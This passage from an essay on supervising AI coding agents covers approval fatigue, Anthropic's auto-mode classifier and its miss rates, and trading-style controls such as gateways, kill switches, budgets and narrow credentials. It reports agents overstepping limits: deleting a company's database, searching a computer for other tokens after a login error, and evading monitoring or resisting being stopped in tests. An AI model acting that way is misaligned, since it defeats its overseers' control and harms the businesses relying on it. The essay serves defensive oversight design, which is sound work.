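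Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped fewer of these actions than either individual approval or review by a model. Software can enforce a rule perfectly and still allow a wrong action that the rule's writer did not anticipate.

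### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but then rely on a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

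In the best-known study of this kind, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers in the 1940s to watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

Approving prompts differs from the task Mackworth gave his volunteers, because each prompt requires a response. Research on security warnings is a closer match. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites evidence that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them, which may also help explain how a Citigroup trader could dismiss 711 warnings at once. But developers who approve commands all day share the volunteers' main difficulty, which is that the event they are looking for almost never happens.

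*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the drawback of frequent prompts by comparing a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500. The second nominally provides more oversight but is more likely to approve a malicious action late in the day. Even a prompt about a harmless command therefore uses up attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous one.

Bainbridge saw another irony in the loss of skill. People usually take over from a machine because something unusual has happened, so they need to understand the process especially well, but they get little practice while the machine does the work. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, which would give them fewer requests and more context for each.

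Many experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching the agent work. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does before it next stops.

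Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as active monitoring. The Decoder gave them less weight, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing information or a correction, but in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. The figures don't measure how often someone interrupted in time to prevent harm.

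### A second model as approver

Anthropic's auto mode is meant to reduce reviewer fatigue by having an AI model, called a classifier, approve or block actions in place of the user. It has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 14, 2026.

The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. The classifier first makes a quick judgment that leans towards blocking, and if that raises a concern, it reasons at greater length.

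| Anthropic's test | Classifier's error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff | Blocked 0.4% that were harmless |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to cases like PocketOS, but it comes from a small sample with only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Vague instructions caused the same problem for the agents that Ji and colleagues tested.

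Anthropic also ran the classifier on the dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more, so asking people to review everything the classifier allowed would have taken a lot of attention and added very little protection.

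Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm, and it sells the product it was evaluating.

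Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios about running software systems. The report is second-hand, and the researchers deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. The test does show a gap, because many of the risky actions were edits to files inside the project, and such edits never reach the classifier.

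Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given how the testers performed after 50 prompts, that advice makes sense only if those reviews are rare enough to get proper attention.

### Trading controls for agents

Crane wants companies to enforce limits themselves on the agents that use their systems, through access tokens and the software that receives the agents' requests. A more general proposal is to place the same kinds of controls on agents that trading firms place on their algorithms.

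| Control in trading | Possible version for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Limits on order size and message rate | At most 20 deleted files an hour and ten e-mails a day |
| Checks that the customer can't change | A gateway that holds the passwords and forwards only permitted requests |
| A record of which algorithm sent each order | A log of every action and approval, which the agent can't edit |
| Kill switch | A control at the gateway that cuts off the agent's access |

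The gateway is the most important of these. The agent would have no passwords, so it would have to send each request to separate software, which would check the request against fixed limits. Someone other than the agent's immediate user would set those limits, much as American brokers must control the limits on their customers' orders. The gateway works only if the agent cannot bypass it. At PocketOS, a token forgotten in a file would have let the agent contact Railway directly.

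Some parts of the proposal already exist. If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, it shuts the agent down, much like the throttle on repeated executions in European trading rules.

Auto mode also has "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. But a user can leave auto mode and run the command anyway, so these are not hard blocks in ESMA's sense.

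In tests, some AI models have evaded monitoring or interfered with attempts to stop them, so a stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. Typing "stop" into a chat is only a request, as Lemkin's code freeze was. Ending the agent's program or cancelling its passwords works whether or not the model follows instructions. As with a half-finished hedge, someone still has to deal with the agent's unfinished work, such as a database with half its records in a new format.

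### Orders have a size, but deletions don't

A broker can add up a customer's orders because each has a price and a quantity. For a customer who buys shares, a limit on the total also caps the loss.

An agent's actions can't be added up this way. Suppose a company lets an agent delete 100 files a day. The agent could delete 100 temporary files without doing any harm, or a single file that is the only copy of the company's customer records. Limiting the amount of data instead wouldn't help much, since an unwanted video may be a million times larger than the key to an encrypted archive. Likewise, sending 200 meeting invitations may do less harm than sending one e-mail that reveals a confidential contract. PocketOS lost everything to one request, which any limit on the number of actions would have allowed.

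To compare its flagged sessions, Anthropic scored the harm of actions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The scores rank actions but can't be added up, because ten actions that each score 1 are not as bad as one leak that scores 10. The score also depends on context, since sending code to a company's private store is routine but sending the same code to a public website is a leak.

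Trading orders are also easier to inspect than an agent's commands. They reach an exchange in a standard format, with the price and quantity in known places. An agent's command may just run a program, so the gateway would have to work out what that program does. That requires judgment, as in auto mode's classifier, rather than a comparison of two numbers.

These are serious problems, but an order's value is also an imperfect measure of harm. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and lost $48 million, while every child order in the Flash Crash looked unremarkable. Brokers use an order's value because software can calculate it beforehand and capping it limits what can go wrong. Agents don't need a universal measure of harm either, as long as software can check something in advance that also limits the damage.

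### Undo, budgets and narrow credentials

**Reversible actions.** Software can often detect whether an action can be undone, even if it can't estimate how much harm the action would do. Railway's 48-hour delay protects databases regardless of their value. A company could similarly hold an agent's e-mails for ten minutes before sending them.

People would then need to approve only the actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. If an agent takes 500 actions a day, that comes to four prompts, close to the five requests that a reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* can read carefully. The estimate is rough because Claude made it from individual actions, without seeing the whole task. If software mislabeled an irreversible action as reversible, no person would review it.

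Being able to undo an action doesn't prevent all of the harm, either. PocketOS got its data back, but in the meantime people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem before the delay ends.

A company could give an agent separate budgets for spending, deleted files and outside e-mails, just as trading firms set separate limits for money, shares and messages. It wouldn't have to convert every action into one unit. A budget of 20 e-mails would stop an agent stuck in a loop from writing to 10,000 customers, but it wouldn't prevent a single disastrous e-mail. Budgets are therefore better suited to repeated errors, like Knight Capital's, than to errors like the one at PocketOS.

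If an agent's credentials don't allow it to delete data, nobody has to judge whether a particular deletion is harmful. Replit now gives its agent read-only access to live databases for this reason. Railway now limits access too when customers connect an agent through its recommended route. They choose which projects the agent can reach, and its tokens expire quickly.

Narrow access takes work to set up because somebody has to decide what each task requires. Broad access saves time until something goes wrong, and brokers had a similar reason to set their customers' limits too high. Agents may also look for other credentials when their own don't work. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer for other tokens. Narrow access therefore protects a company only if the company also keeps broader credentials out of the agent's reach.

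Either a narrow token or an undo period would probably have saved PocketOS's database, and nobody would have had to estimate what the data was worth. Neither helps when an agent misuses access it needs. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions must be able to send e-mail, and it may promise a refund the company doesn't offer. The e-mail would be within the agent's budget and permissions, and nobody could take it back after the ten-minute delay. A person could catch the error by reading the draft, if the agent writes few enough e-mails for someone to read them all.
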